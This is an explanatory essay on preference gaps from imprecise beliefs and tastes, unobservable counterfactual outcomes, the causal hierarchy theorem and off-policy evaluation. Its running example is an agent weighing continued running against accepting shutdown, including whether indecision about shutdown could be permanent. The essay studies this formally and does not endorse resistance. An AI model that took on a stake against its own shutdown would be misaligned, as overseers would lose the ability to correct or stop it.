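# Outcomes an Agent Can Never Observe, and Whether They Leave Its Preferences Permanently Unsettled

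## Preference gaps from imprecise beliefs, and the argument that some are permanent

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on its beliefs and values. People, firms and some computer programs are agents. Much of what an agent knows comes from observing the results of its own actions, but this evidence has two limits. The agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently, and it can observe results only while it is running. If operators switch off a program halfway through a job, it won't find out how the job went unless they later switch it on again.

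Outcomes an agent cannot observe matter to its choice when the value of an option depends on them. An agent with only a vague idea of what would happen after its own shutdown may be unable to rank shutting down against continuing to run. Since it will never observe what happens, one might conclude that it will never be able to rank them. Judging this argument requires results from economics and philosophy on how vague beliefs affect preferences, and results from statistics and learning theory on which outcomes a given body of data can reveal.

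### Gaps and ties

The standard theory of rational choice assumes *completeness*, which means that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, describe a patient choosing between two treatments. One is expected to add 20 years of life at 70 percent quality, and the other 15 years at 90 percent. Many people would have trouble saying which they prefer, but it would be odd to call them indifferent.

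An agent has a *preference gap* between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. We can test for a gap by slightly improving one option. If the agent is indifferent, any improvement breaks the tie, so someone indifferent between two identical mugs will take whichever comes with a free cookie. An extra week of life on the first treatment probably won't settle the patient's choice, so the patient has a gap.

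A preference gap can show up in behavior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out. This is a reply to some economists, who would object that we may as well call whichever treatment the patient ends up with the preferred one. Call the slightly better version of A "A-plus". An agent with a gap between A and B may be willing to take B over A and B over A-plus, though it would never take A over A-plus. An agent indifferent between A and B would not take B over A-plus.

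### Sets of beliefs and the unanimity rule

Preference gaps can come from an agent's beliefs. Most formal work represents an agent's opinions by a single probability function, which gives every proposition one number. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second coin, of unknown bias, has never been tossed. A single function will typically give heads 0.5 for both, even though only the first number is based on evidence. The alternative is to use a *set of beliefs*, a collection of probability functions (also called a "credal set" or "set of priors"). Every function in the set gives heads 0.5 for the first coin, but for the second the functions may together cover every value from 0 to 1.

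Defenders of single probabilities disagree. They reply that assigning 0.5 is how an agent suspends judgment, and that the coins differ in how they respond to evidence, since one more toss hardly changes the probability for the first coin but changes it a good deal for the second. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks precision is the wrong ideal. He says an agent with a determinate probability for every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due". The dispute matters because an agent with one probability function and one fixed scale of values has no preference gaps.

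When the agent learns E, it drops any probability function in its set that gave E probability zero. It updates each remaining function p by Bayes' rule, replacing p(X) with p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E). The updated functions make up its new set of beliefs.

A set of beliefs does not yet determine any preferences. For that the agent needs a rule, and the economist Truman Bewley (1986) supplied the best-known one in a theory that removes completeness from the standard axioms. Under the *unanimity rule*, the agent prefers option f to option g only if

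E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in its set of beliefs,

where u is its utility function and E_p the expected value under p. If the set has one member, this is ordinary expected utility. If some functions favor f and others favor g, the agent has a *belief-based gap*.

For example, an agent partway through a long piece of work can either stay on and finish, which is worth 0.55 for sure, or accept shutdown and leave the work to others. *Shutdown* here means the event after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions, unless someone later restores it. Shutdown is worth 1 if the others complete the work well and 0 if they do not, so under a probability function that gives them probability p of success, its expected value is p.

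Suppose the agent's probabilities for success range from 0.3 to 0.8. Shutdown is then worth between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the probability function, while staying on is worth 0.55. Neither option is better under every function. This would still be true if a small bonus raised the value of staying on to 0.56. The agent would prefer staying on only if it were worth more than 0.8.

Evidence can settle the choice by narrowing the span.

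| Span for success | Staying on (0.55) against shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.8 | Gap |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Shutdown preferred |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Staying on preferred |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Gap |

With a span of 0.6 to 0.7, even the most pessimistic function puts shutdown above 0.55, which settles the choice. The span in the last row is just as narrow, but the gap remains because 0.55 lies inside it. A span of 0.6 to 1 is four times as wide and leaves no gap.

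The agent could get from the first row to the second by learning of 40 similar handovers, of which 27 went well. Suppose every function in its set treats those handovers as cases of the same kind as the agent's own, and gives its starting probability the weight of ten earlier cases. Bayes' rule then takes a starting probability p to (10p + 27) / 50, so the lowest value moves from 0.3 to 0.6 and the highest from 0.8 to 0.7. The gap closes even though the agent has not seen its own shutdown. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the handovers are cases of the same kind.

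Whether there is a gap also depends on the decision rule, and economists have proposed rules that never leave one. If an agent ranks options by their worst expected value, it stays on, because 0.55 is higher than 0.3. It could instead give weight α to the worst value and 1 − α to the best. Shutdown then scores 0.8 − 0.5α, which equals 0.55 when α is one half, and any heavier weight on the worst case favors staying on. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, fitted a model of this weighted kind to the investment choices of 154 people. It explained the choices of 42.9 percent of them better than a model with a single probability function, and the single-function model did better for 44.8 percent. So imprecise beliefs may well shape a person's choices without leaving gaps in their preferences.

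Bewley kept the gaps and added an *inertia* assumption that the agent keeps to the status quo unless some alternative is better under every function. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) explains that this assumption is meant to stop an agent with gaps from making a series of choices that do not fit together. In the example, the agent stays on if running is the status quo and accepts shutdown if shutdown is, which is relevant to building agents that accept shutdown. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) instead ties gaps to the stakes, so that a preference is indeterminate when the agent's confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the importance of the decision. On that theory, an agent might easily rank staying on against shutdown for a trivial job but fail to do so for an important one.

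### Gaps that come from tastes

An agent can know everything relevant about its options and still have a gap. Suppose it cares about two things, say the quality of the work and the wishes of its operators, and has no fixed exchange rate between them. Staying on scores 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second. Shutdown scores 0.3 and 0.8. The first value has weight w and the second 1 − w, and the agent's values leave w anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The totals are:

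- staying on: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- shutdown: 0.3w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.5w

Shutdown scores higher at w = 0.3, by 0.65 to 0.41, while staying on scores higher at w = 0.7, by 0.69 to 0.45. The ranking flips at w = 0.5, in the middle of the permitted range. This is a *taste-based gap*. It passes the slight-improvement test, like the other gap, but it involves no probabilities, so learning how likely things are will not close it; the agent would have to settle what it values.

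Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, formalized the distinction between "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". They started from the Anscombe–Aumann framework, a standard model in which each option assigns a lottery with known odds to every possible state of the world, and dropped the completeness axiom. Indecisiveness in beliefs corresponds to Bewley's model, which has many probability functions and one utility function. Indecisiveness in tastes corresponds to a model with one probability function and many utility functions, for which Ok and colleagues supplied the axioms. They also showed that, given the usual independence and continuity axioms, a condition of partial completeness characterizes the two models jointly.

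An agent may have preference gaps that come from both its beliefs and its tastes. In the general representation that Karni and Vierø use, the agent prefers f to g only if f has higher expected utility under every pairing of a probability function from one set with a utility function from another. Bewley's model is the special case with only one utility function. If there is instead only one probability function, the remaining gaps come from tastes alone.

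Karni and Vierø also show how to measure the two sources separately. To measure imprecision in belief, one offers the agent a choice between a bet on an event and a lottery with the same prizes and known odds, and finds the range of odds over which it cannot choose. For the agent in the shutdown example, that range runs from 0.3 to 0.8, which gives a measure of 0.5. They prove that this measure equals the width of the agent's range of probabilities for the event, whatever the prizes or the agent's attitude to risk. To measure imprecision in taste, one offers a choice between a lottery with known odds and guaranteed sums of money. Beliefs about the event play no part in that comparison, so any range of indecision must come from the agent's attitude to risk.

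Zaffalon and Miranda (2015) point out in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* that splitting a set of expected utilities into a set of probabilities (the agent's beliefs) and a set of utilities (its tastes) requires axioms of *state-independence*. Roughly, a given prize must be worth the same to the agent in every state of the world. If the value of finished work depended on what happens after shutdown, we might not be able to tell from the agent's choices whether a gap in its preferences came from its beliefs or its tastes.

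### Which source dominates in people

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, studied this question experimentally by asking 639 Americans, recruited online, to rank pairs of gambles. The gambles paid out according to whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One paid $9 for a non-verb and $11 for a verb, and another paid $14 for a non-verb and $2 for a verb. Someone who cares only about expected money would value these two equally if they put the chance of a verb at 5/14, or about 36 percent. A person whose beliefs ranged from 30 to 40 percent would therefore have a preference gap between the two gambles.

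Participants made 50 such comparisons and could answer each in four ways: the first gamble ranks higher, the second does, they rank exactly the same, or "I don't know". An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and predicted what they would choose in a new question, and the experimenters based payment on that prediction. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so participants had little reason to invent a ranking. In a separate round, the same people had to choose between the gambles in each pair.

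About 39 percent of participants reported at least one gap, though gaps made up only about 3 percent of all comparisons. Beliefs mattered less than one might expect. Of the 47 percent of participants who said they were unsure of their probability for a verb, 43 percent reported a gap, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. This difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.075). One participant was sure that the chance was 40 percent and still could not rank 14 pairs. Among those who were unsure, participants who gave a wider range of probabilities did not report more gaps. Nielsen and Rigotti then told two further groups of about 150 people each the probability, either one third or one half. In these groups, 37 percent reported a gap, nearly the same share as before. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps in their data come mainly from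 imprecise tastes, in this case an unsettled attitude to risk.

That is good evidence about small bets on dictionary words but weaker evidence about deep ignorance. The participants could look at a month of past words, 10 of 30 of them verbs, and those who were unsure gave ranges that averaged only 19 percentage points, against 50 in the shutdown example. When Nielsen and Rigotti did not tell another 200 people all the payoffs, 36 percent could not rank two gambles that each paid $14 in one case and a different unknown sum in the other. Those gaps look much more like a lack of knowledge. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, also found a larger role for beliefs. About half the subjects in their experiment, which used prospects of unknown probability, behaved consistently with a variant of Bewley's model.

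What to do about a preference gap depends on its source. Nielsen and Rigotti use the example of a person who cannot choose between two insurance policies. Information about the likelihood of illness should help if the person doesn't know how likely illness is, but it won't help if the person has no settled attitude to risk. A belief-based gap therefore seems curable, provided that the agent can get the information.

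### Four kinds of hidden outcome

Sometimes an agent can't observe an outcome. In statistics, a *potential outcome* is the result a case would show under a given action, whether or not anyone takes that action. The potential outcome of an action not taken in that case is a *counterfactual outcome*. Outcomes can stay hidden from the agent in at least four ways.

- Two outcomes of one case. A patient either takes a drug today or does not. The doctor sees one result and never the other, however many patients come through the door.
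- The outcome of an action never tried. A clinic that has never prescribed the drug has no record of what it does to anybody.
- An outcome that goes unreported even when the agent takes the action. A doctor sends patients to a distant hospital, and nobody writes back.
- Events after the observer stops. The agent in the example chooses shutdown, the others carry on with the work or bungle it, and the agent is no longer running when the result comes in.

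One outcome can be hidden in several of these ways. An agent that has never been shut down has no record of the action and cannot see what follows it. The remedies differ. The clinic can start prescribing the drug and the hospital can start writing letters, but a doctor can never see both results for the same patient on the same day.

### The argument for permanence

Put the pieces together and there is a simple argument that some belief-based gaps never close.

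1. The ranking of two options depends on outcomes that the agent cannot witness.
2. Nothing that the agent does witness bears on those outcomes.
3. The agent's initial beliefs about them are wide enough to leave a gap.
4. Rational updating keeps those beliefs that wide.

Therefore the gap is permanent: nothing the agent could observe while it runs will close it.

Premise 1 holds in the shutdown example because the value of shutdown depends entirely on what others do afterwards. Premise 2 is a much stronger claim, and it does not follow from premise 1. Someone who leaves money in a will never sees what the heirs do with it, but may have known them for thirty years and so have evidence about what they will do. The agent with 40 handovers to study was in a similar position. For premise 2 to hold, the hypotheses that the work would go well and that it would not must be *observationally equivalent*,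 meaning that everything the agent could observe is equally probable under both.

Premise 3 fails for an agent with a single precise probability, and for an agent whose span, however wide, lies entirely on one side of 0.55. Premise 4 depends on what Bayes' rule does to each function in the set when the evidence does not bear on the question, and on whether an agent could have good reason to narrow its beliefs in some other way.

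## The fundamental problem of causal inference

Nobody can observe two potential outcomes of the same case. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*.

Holland's notation starts with a population of *units*, which may be patients, schoolchildren or plots of land. Each unit u can receive a treatment t or a control c, and Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) are its potential outcomes under the two. The causal effect of t on u is the difference

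Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

We can observe only one of these two terms. Holland's example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program and then takes a test. The same child can't also spend that year on the standard program, so we can never observe the new program's effect on that child.

### Two ways around the problem

Holland emphasized the word "observe", since we may still know a good deal about an outcome we did not see. When you flick a switch and the light comes on, you are confident that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That confidence depends on assuming that the room behaves the same way from one minute to the next. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, you would be less sure.

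Holland's "scientific solution" relies on assumptions of this sort. A researcher may assume that a unit's response does not depend on when it is measured, and that the control has no lasting effect. The researcher can then apply c, measure the response, apply t and measure again. Or the researcher may assume *unit homogeneity*, that two units would respond identically, and treat only one of them. Laboratory scientists prepare specimens carefully to make this assumption plausible, but they cannot prove it this way. An agent makes a similar assumption when it infers what would follow its own shutdown from what followed the shutdown of others.

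The statistical solution gives up on the individual unit and asks about the average causal effect T over the whole population:

T = E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c).

The second equality is useful because different units can supply the two averages. But the average response among units that received t may differ from E(Y_t), the average if every unit received t. Doctors who give a drug only to their sickest patients will see poor results even from a good drug. Assigning the treatment at random makes the assignment independent of the potential outcomes, so each group's average response estimates the average for the whole population. This works only if some units receive each action, so it can't help with actions nobody has tried.

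In Holland's view, both solutions depend on assumptions that are usually untestable. Randomization makes independence plausible, but applying the average effect to one patient requires the further assumption that the treatment has the same effect on everybody. Comparing average effects across subgroups can disprove this assumption but can't prove it. When the outcome is either success or failure, the effect on each person can only be 1, 0 or −1, so if the average effect is 0.2, the effect must differ between people.

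### What a randomized trial leaves open

Suppose that in a very large randomized trial 70 percent of patients recover with the treatment and 50 percent recover without it. The average effect is 0.2, but we can't tell from these rates exactly how many patients the treatment helps and how many it harms.

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) sorts patients into four types by their pair of potential outcomes. Here h is the share of patients whom the treatment harms, meaning those who would recover only without it.

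| The treatment is | With it | Without it | Share | If h = 0 | If h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Recovers | Does not | 0.2 + h | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Does not | Recovers | h | 0 | 0.3 |
| Harmless | Recovers | Recovers | 0.5 − h | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Useless | Does not | Does not | 0.3 − h | 0.3 | 0 |

The share column follows from the two recovery rates. Patients who recover without the treatment make up 0.5 of the population and are either "harmful" or "harmless" cases, so the harmless cases make up 0.5 − h. Patients who recover with it make up 0.7 and are either "useful" or harmless cases, so the useful cases make up 0.7 − (0.5 − h) = 0.2 + h. The remaining share is 0.3 − h. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.3, and the share of useful cases lies between 0.2 and 0.5.

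Every value in those ranges is consistent with the trial. The treatment might rescue one patient in five and harm nobody, or it might rescue half of them and harm three in ten. A larger trial would estimate 0.7 and 0.5 more precisely but would not distinguish between these cases. The range from 0 to 0.3 is the *identified set* for h, the values that remain possible however much data of the available kind anyone collects. In general, if the recovery rates are p_t and p_c, the harmed share is at least p_c − p_t (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p_c and 1 − p_t. These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

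### When the hidden share affects a preference

Many agents' preferences don't depend on h. If an agent values only recoveries, treating is worth 0.7 and withholding treatment is worth 0.5 whatever h is, so the agent has no preference gap even if its beliefs about h are very imprecise.

Other agents care about how a bad result came about. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a survival rate of 80 percent, but Richens and colleagues hold that doctors systematically favor the first, which never kills anyone. They define the harm of an action as the expected amount by which a person ends up worse off than under some default action, here no treatment.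 By this definition, the first treatment does no harm and the second does harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. Calculating these figures requires the example's assumptions about how the treatments work. Given only the survival rates with and without treatment, the harm of either one could be anything from 0 to 0.2.

To build an aversion to harm into an agent's values, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from ordinary utility:

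value = utility − λ × harm,

where λ measures how harm-averse the agent is. In the trial above, withholding treatment is the default and is worth 0.5. Treating is worth 0.7 − λh, so its net value is 0.2 − λh. With λ = 1, the net value runs from −0.1, if h is 0.3, up to 0.2, if h is 0. An agent whose set of beliefs covers that whole range has a belief-based gap under the unanimity rule. With λ below two thirds the gap goes away, because even the worst case then favors treating.

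This gap satisfies the second premise of the argument for permanence, because h = 0 and h = 0.3 are observationally equivalent in such trials. Even if the agent ran the trial forever and saw the result of every action it took, the data would not distinguish between the two hypotheses.

An agent might get around the gap by using a different decision rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues study rules that minimize the largest possible expected loss relative to some comparison policy. In the example, with λ = 1, treating everyone could be at most 0.1 worse than treating no one, while treating no one could be 0.2 worse than treating everyone. An agent that measures its losses against a policy of never treating will not treat, since that guarantees a loss of zero. An agent that measures them against a policy with full knowledge of h will treat, because it then risks losing 0.1 instead of 0.2. When Ben-Michael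 and colleagues used real data on right heart catheterization, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the rules they learned for when to use it also varied substantially with the comparison policy and the weight on harm. A rule of this kind can therefore produce a choice, but that choice depends heavily on a comparison policy that the evidence does not determine.

### Dawid's objection

Some statisticians think the harmed share should play no part in the decision. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objects that we can never observe counterfactual outcomes or test our modeling assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may be sensitive to those assumptions. For predicting the effects of an action, Dawid considers counterfactual arguments "unnecessary and potentially misleading". A doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know how patients fare with and without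 the treatment, and a trial supplies both, so an agent that reasons this way has no gap in its preferences in the example. Dawid developed this view into a decision-theoretic approach to causality, which needs only a small extension of standard statistical methods and no potential outcomes (Dawid, 2014).

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) add in *Counterfactual Harm* that minimizing harm can give an agent cyclic preferences. They imagine three options for latent tuberculosis. With no treatment, one sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant disease. Weak antibiotics cure one sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant strain. From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection, cure with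 side effects, and cure without them.

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the new one makes at least as many patients better off as worse off. The doctor would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, because between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better on them, and then from strong to weak antibiotics, for which the range is the same. Yet between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the two switches leave most patients worse off than at the start. Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility compared with standard care. This definition requires only the outcome rates under each treatment, and it cannot produce a cycle. If the six outcomes are worth 1 to 6 points, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5.

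The tuberculosis example is a good argument against counting winners and losers, but a weaker one against the penalty that Richens and colleagues propose, which takes account of how much worse off a person is. With one fixed default, that penalty also gives every option a single value, so preferences based on it cannot form a cycle. The cycle arises only if the baseline changes each time the doctor switches. An agent with a fixed default avoids the cycle, but must justify its choice of default.

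Defenders of counterfactual harm reply to Dawid that the concept captures something people do value. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that a utility function defined only on results cannot distinguish a patient whom the treatment killed from one who would have died regardless. Researchers dispute whether this distinction requires counterfactuals. Mueller and Pearl claimed in 2023 that certain notions of harm were impossible to express without them. According to Sawant and Stensrud, later work, including a paper by Dawid and Senn, showed that those notions have a clear interventionist formulation when outcomes are binary.

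Dawid is surely right that no trial of this kind can check a decision that depends on h. That doesn't make caring about h a mistake, because an agent's values need not be limited to things it can measure. But an agent that cares about h has to accept a gap in its preferences, rely on an assumption about how the treatment works, or adopt a decision rule that settles the matter another way.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

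A general result shows that, in nearly all cases, even a more complex trial and a cleverer analysis could not extract the harmed share from the same sort of data. The result concerns a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three layers. The first layer covers what we see, such as whether people who take aspirin have fewer headaches. The second covers what happens if we do something, such as take an aspirin. The third covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

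In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) represent a situation by a *structural causal model*. The model consists of functions that each set the value of one variable from its causes and unobserved background factors, together with a probability distribution over those factors. A complete model determines the answers to questions in all three layers of the hierarchy, which cover observations, experiments and counterfactuals. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost all such models, data from one layer do not determine all the answers in the layers above. Even knowing the results of every possible experiment would therefore almost always leave some counterfactual questions unanswered.

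*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a small example of the problem. A fair coin decides whether a person gets a treatment. A second coin, which nobody sees, decides whether that person will recover only if treated or only if untreated. Half of the treated recover and so do half of the untreated, so the treatment appears useless in experiments, even though it helps half the people and harms the other half. All experiments on treatment and recovery would come out the same way if the treatment did nothing and the hidden coin alone decided who recovered.

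"Almost all" has a technical meaning here: the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random would have probability zero of being one. An exception occurs when everyone recovers with a treatment and no one recovers without it, because the upper and lower bounds on the harmed share are then both zero. Ibeling and Icard prove a *topological* version of the theorem, in which the exceptions form a "meager" set, a different mathematical sense of negligible. Because of a known link between topology and testing, this version implies that no statistical test could verify that a situation is one of the exceptions. This proves Holland's remark about untestable assumptions, since any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments is also statistically unverifiable, even if we know the order in time of all the variables.

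The theorem does not rule out knowledge from other sources. Bareinboim and colleagues note that in parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists may know the mechanisms and can then compute what would have happened. Partial knowledge, such as a diagram of which variables influence which, also allows some inferences from one layer to the next.

### Counterfactuals that an experiment can reach

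Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, showed that direct experiments can reach part of the third layer, though researchers had long assumed they could reach none of it. They call a distribution *realizable* if some sequence of physical actions draws samples from it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes this from whether a counterfactual is well defined, since a model can specify one that no available experiment measures.

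Raghavan and Bareinboim start from the physical constraint that a unit can go through any given causal mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug and then an antidote may have developed a tolerance, and so is in effect a new patient. Holland's problem follows as a special case, since observing both Y_t and Y_c would mean running the same mechanism twice on one unit. But some counterfactual questions can be answered without doing this. An experimenter can ask patients which treatment they would choose, record their answers, and then assign treatment at random. The results show how people who would have refused the drug do when they take it, even though that question seems to involve two different worlds.

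A second technique changes the input to one part of a system and leaves the rest alone. Raghavan and Bareinboim imagine auditors who suspect that an automated speed camera penalizes red cars. A car's color might also affect its speed, because other drivers may react to it. If the auditors recolor a blue car red in the video footage, they can learn how the camera would have judged a red car driven exactly as the blue one was.

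To decide whether such an experiment is possible, one traces every outcome in the question back through the variables that influence it. If experimenters can alter each mechanism's input separately, the distribution is realizable exactly when no variable must appear under two different conditions. The question of whether an untreated patient who died would have lived with treatment fails this test, and so does the harmed share h.

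Realizable counterfactuals can improve decisions. In a simulated example, a woman wants to stay within a daily limit on social media, and the platform exploits her habits. She succeeds on 65 percent of days if she follows her inclination to use her phone or her computer, and on 70 percent if she ignores it. She succeeds on 75 percent if she notes her inclination and picks the device that works best given that inclination. She reaches 80 percent if she also checks which advertisements she gets on a trial login.

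Raghavan and Bareinboim present their result as an answer to Dawid's charge, which they quote, that counterfactuals are untestable. The answer works for the distributions they can sample, but the joint distribution of Y_t and Y_c still cannot be sampled. They confirm this limit in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), where they prove that if no experiment could sample a counterfactual quantity even in principle, then no combination of realizable data and a causal diagram determines its exact value.

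Such data can still narrow the range, sometimes by enough to settle a choice. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated an addiction program that has to decide whom to counsel, where the benefit of counseling depends on a person's pair of potential outcomes. Ordinary experiments put the average benefit between −1.3 and 1.6, so it is unclear whether counseling everyone is worthwhile. They then separated people by whether the program would normally have counseled them. The benefit was between 5.7 and 11.6 for those it would normally have passed over, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those it would normally have counseled.

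The same thing could happen in the trial with recovery rates of 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose half of the patients are inclined to take the treatment, and recover at a rate of 0.9 with it and 0.3 without it. The other half are inclined to refuse, and recover at a rate of 0.5 with it and 0.7 without it. These rates average out to the original figures. The bounds on the harmed share are now 0 to 0.1 among the willing and 0.2 to 0.5 among the unwilling. With a penalty weight of 1, treating the willing has a net value of at least 0.5, and treating the unwilling has a net value of −0.4 at best. The agent can now rank the options for both groups, though it still cannot tell which patients the treatment harms.

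## Estimating the value of actions that were never taken

The trials in the last section gave results for both treatments, but never both for the same patient. Records from ordinary practice usually have larger gaps. A hospital that follows a strict guideline may have given a drug to one in a hundred patients of a certain kind, or to none. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data gathered under one way of acting to estimate how well another would do.

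### Importance weighting

The data are a log of cases, each with a situation x (such as a patient's age and test results), the action a that the hospital took, and the result r. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. The hospital followed the *behavior policy* π_b, and we want to estimate the value of the *target policy* π_e, which is the average result of following it.

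The standard estimator multiplies each logged result by a weight and averages over the log:

estimated value = average of [π_e(a | x) / π_b(a | x)] × r.

Suppose a hospital gives a drug to one patient in ten, chosen at random, and we want to know how patients would do if they all got it. We give each treated patient a weight of 10, to represent that patient and nine similar patients who didn't get the drug. Untreated patients get a weight of zero.

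To see why this works, let q(x, a) be the average result of action a in situation x. The behavior policy takes a with probability π_b(a | x), so the expected contribution of a is

π_b(a | x) × [π_e(a | x) / π_b(a | x)] × q(x, a) = π_e(a | x) × q(x, a).

The behavior policy's probability cancels, and summing over the actions gives the target policy's value in that situation, so the estimator is unbiased. The cancellation requires *overlap*, which means that π_b(a | x) is above zero wherever π_e(a | x) is above zero. If overlap fails, the sum leaves out any action that the target policy might take but the behavior policy never does.

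Other estimators also need overlap. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) describes the two most common. The "direct method" fits a model of q to the log and averages its predictions, while the "doubly robust" method also uses weighted results to correct the model's errors. If the hospital never took an action in some situation, the model's prediction for it is an extrapolation, and the log has no results for that action in that situation with which to correct the prediction.

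### Rare actions and long plans

An action that the behavior policy takes 1 percent of the time gets a weight of 100 if the target policy always takes it. Suppose the action succeeds half the time. A log of 10,000 cases will contain it about 100 times, and the standard error of the estimate will be about 0.07. If the hospital had taken the action in all 10,000 cases, the standard error would have been 0.005. Reaching that precision under the behavior policy would take about 2 million cases.

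If the hospital never took the action, every case in the log has a weight of zero and the formula returns zero, whatever the action is worth. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that in small samples this estimate can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased estimate with large weights, even though it is uninformative. With 100 cases in the example above, the unbiased estimate has a mean squared error of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for always returning zero.

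The problem is much worse for sequences of actions, because the weights multiply across steps. Suppose the target policy is a fixed plan of 20 two-way choices, and the behavior policy chose each option with probability 1/2 at each step. A logged run matches the plan with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. A matching run gets a weight of about a million, and every other run gets zero.

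Even when two policies are similar, the weights can vary greatly over a long run. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, note that if the weights at each step are independent and identically distributed, the mean squared weight of a run of T steps is that of a single step raised to the power T. Suppose the behavior policy tosses a fair coin and the target policy picks the first option 60 percent of the time. The weights at each step are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, with a mean square of 1.04. The mean square is 2.2 after 20 steps and about 2,550 after 200. When only long-run averages matter, some methods avoid multiplying the weights by comparing how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. This helps with long sequences, but the behavior policy must still reach every combination that the target policy does.

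### Two worlds with the same records

Learning about rare actions is slow. If an action has zero probability of being taken, learning about it from the log alone is impossible, and there is a short proof of this.

Suppose the hospital never prescribes drug D. In World A, everyone who took D would recover. In World B, nobody would. The two worlds have the same patients, the same behavior policy and the same results for every other treatment. In either world, the probability of a particular log of n cases is the product, over all the cases, of

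p(x) × π_b(a | x) × p(r | x, a).

The worlds differ only in p(r | x, D). That factor appears only in the probabilities of logs that contain D, and those probabilities are zero. Every log therefore has the same probability in both worlds, however large n is, so the two hypotheses are observationally equivalent. The proof still holds if the hospital adjusts its choices based on earlier results, as long as it never chooses D.

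A better statistical method can't solve this problem. Any method gives the same answer when applied to the same log, but the true value of prescribing D to everyone is 1 in World A and 0 in World B. Whatever the answer, its errors in the two worlds add up to at least 1, so the method's average error is 0.5 or more in at least one of them.

The proof fails if the hospital prescribes D even 1 percent of the time. The chance that 500 cases would include no use of D is then below 1 percent, and a single result would distinguish World A from World B. Statisticians therefore distinguish *structural* violations of overlap, where the probability is exactly zero, from *practical* ones, where it is positive but tiny. Susmann, McClean and Díaz note in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) that practical violations leave the average effect identifiable but can make the variance of estimates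 very large.

In a sequence, one impossible step is enough to cause a structural violation. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (2026) gives the example of patients who lose a lot of weight early in a treatment and have no side effects. Such patients are common, but they may essentially never stop at six months, so their records do not show what stopping would do. If nobody in a group ever starts a strategy, the data cannot narrow its average result beyond the range of possible outcomes. If people start it and the impossible step comes later, the data narrow that range somewhat.

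The harmed share h remained unknown even after unlimited trials of both treatments, but the hospital can find out about D by prescribing it. Some agents, though, will have reasons never to try an action. The proof also assumes that World A and World B are both plausible, and neither is if D is a generic copy of a drug the hospital prescribes every day. The second premise of the argument for permanence, that nothing the agent witnesses bears on the hidden outcome, can therefore fail for an untried action if the agent has reason to connect that action to ones it has tried.

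### Worst-case bounds

How much can an agent conclude without any such grounds? The economist Charles Manski answered this in 1990, and the epidemiologist James Robins had reached similar results independently a year earlier. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the bounds by splitting the population into people who took the action and people who did not. If everyone took it, the success rate would be

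(success rate of the takers) × (share of takers) + (success rate of the others, had they taken it) × (share of others).

Suppose half the people took the action and 60 percent of them succeeded. They contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the overall success rate. The success rate that the other half would have had can't be observed and could be anything from 0 to 1, so they contribute between 0 and 0.5. If everyone had taken the action, the overall success rate would therefore have been between 0.3 and 0.8.

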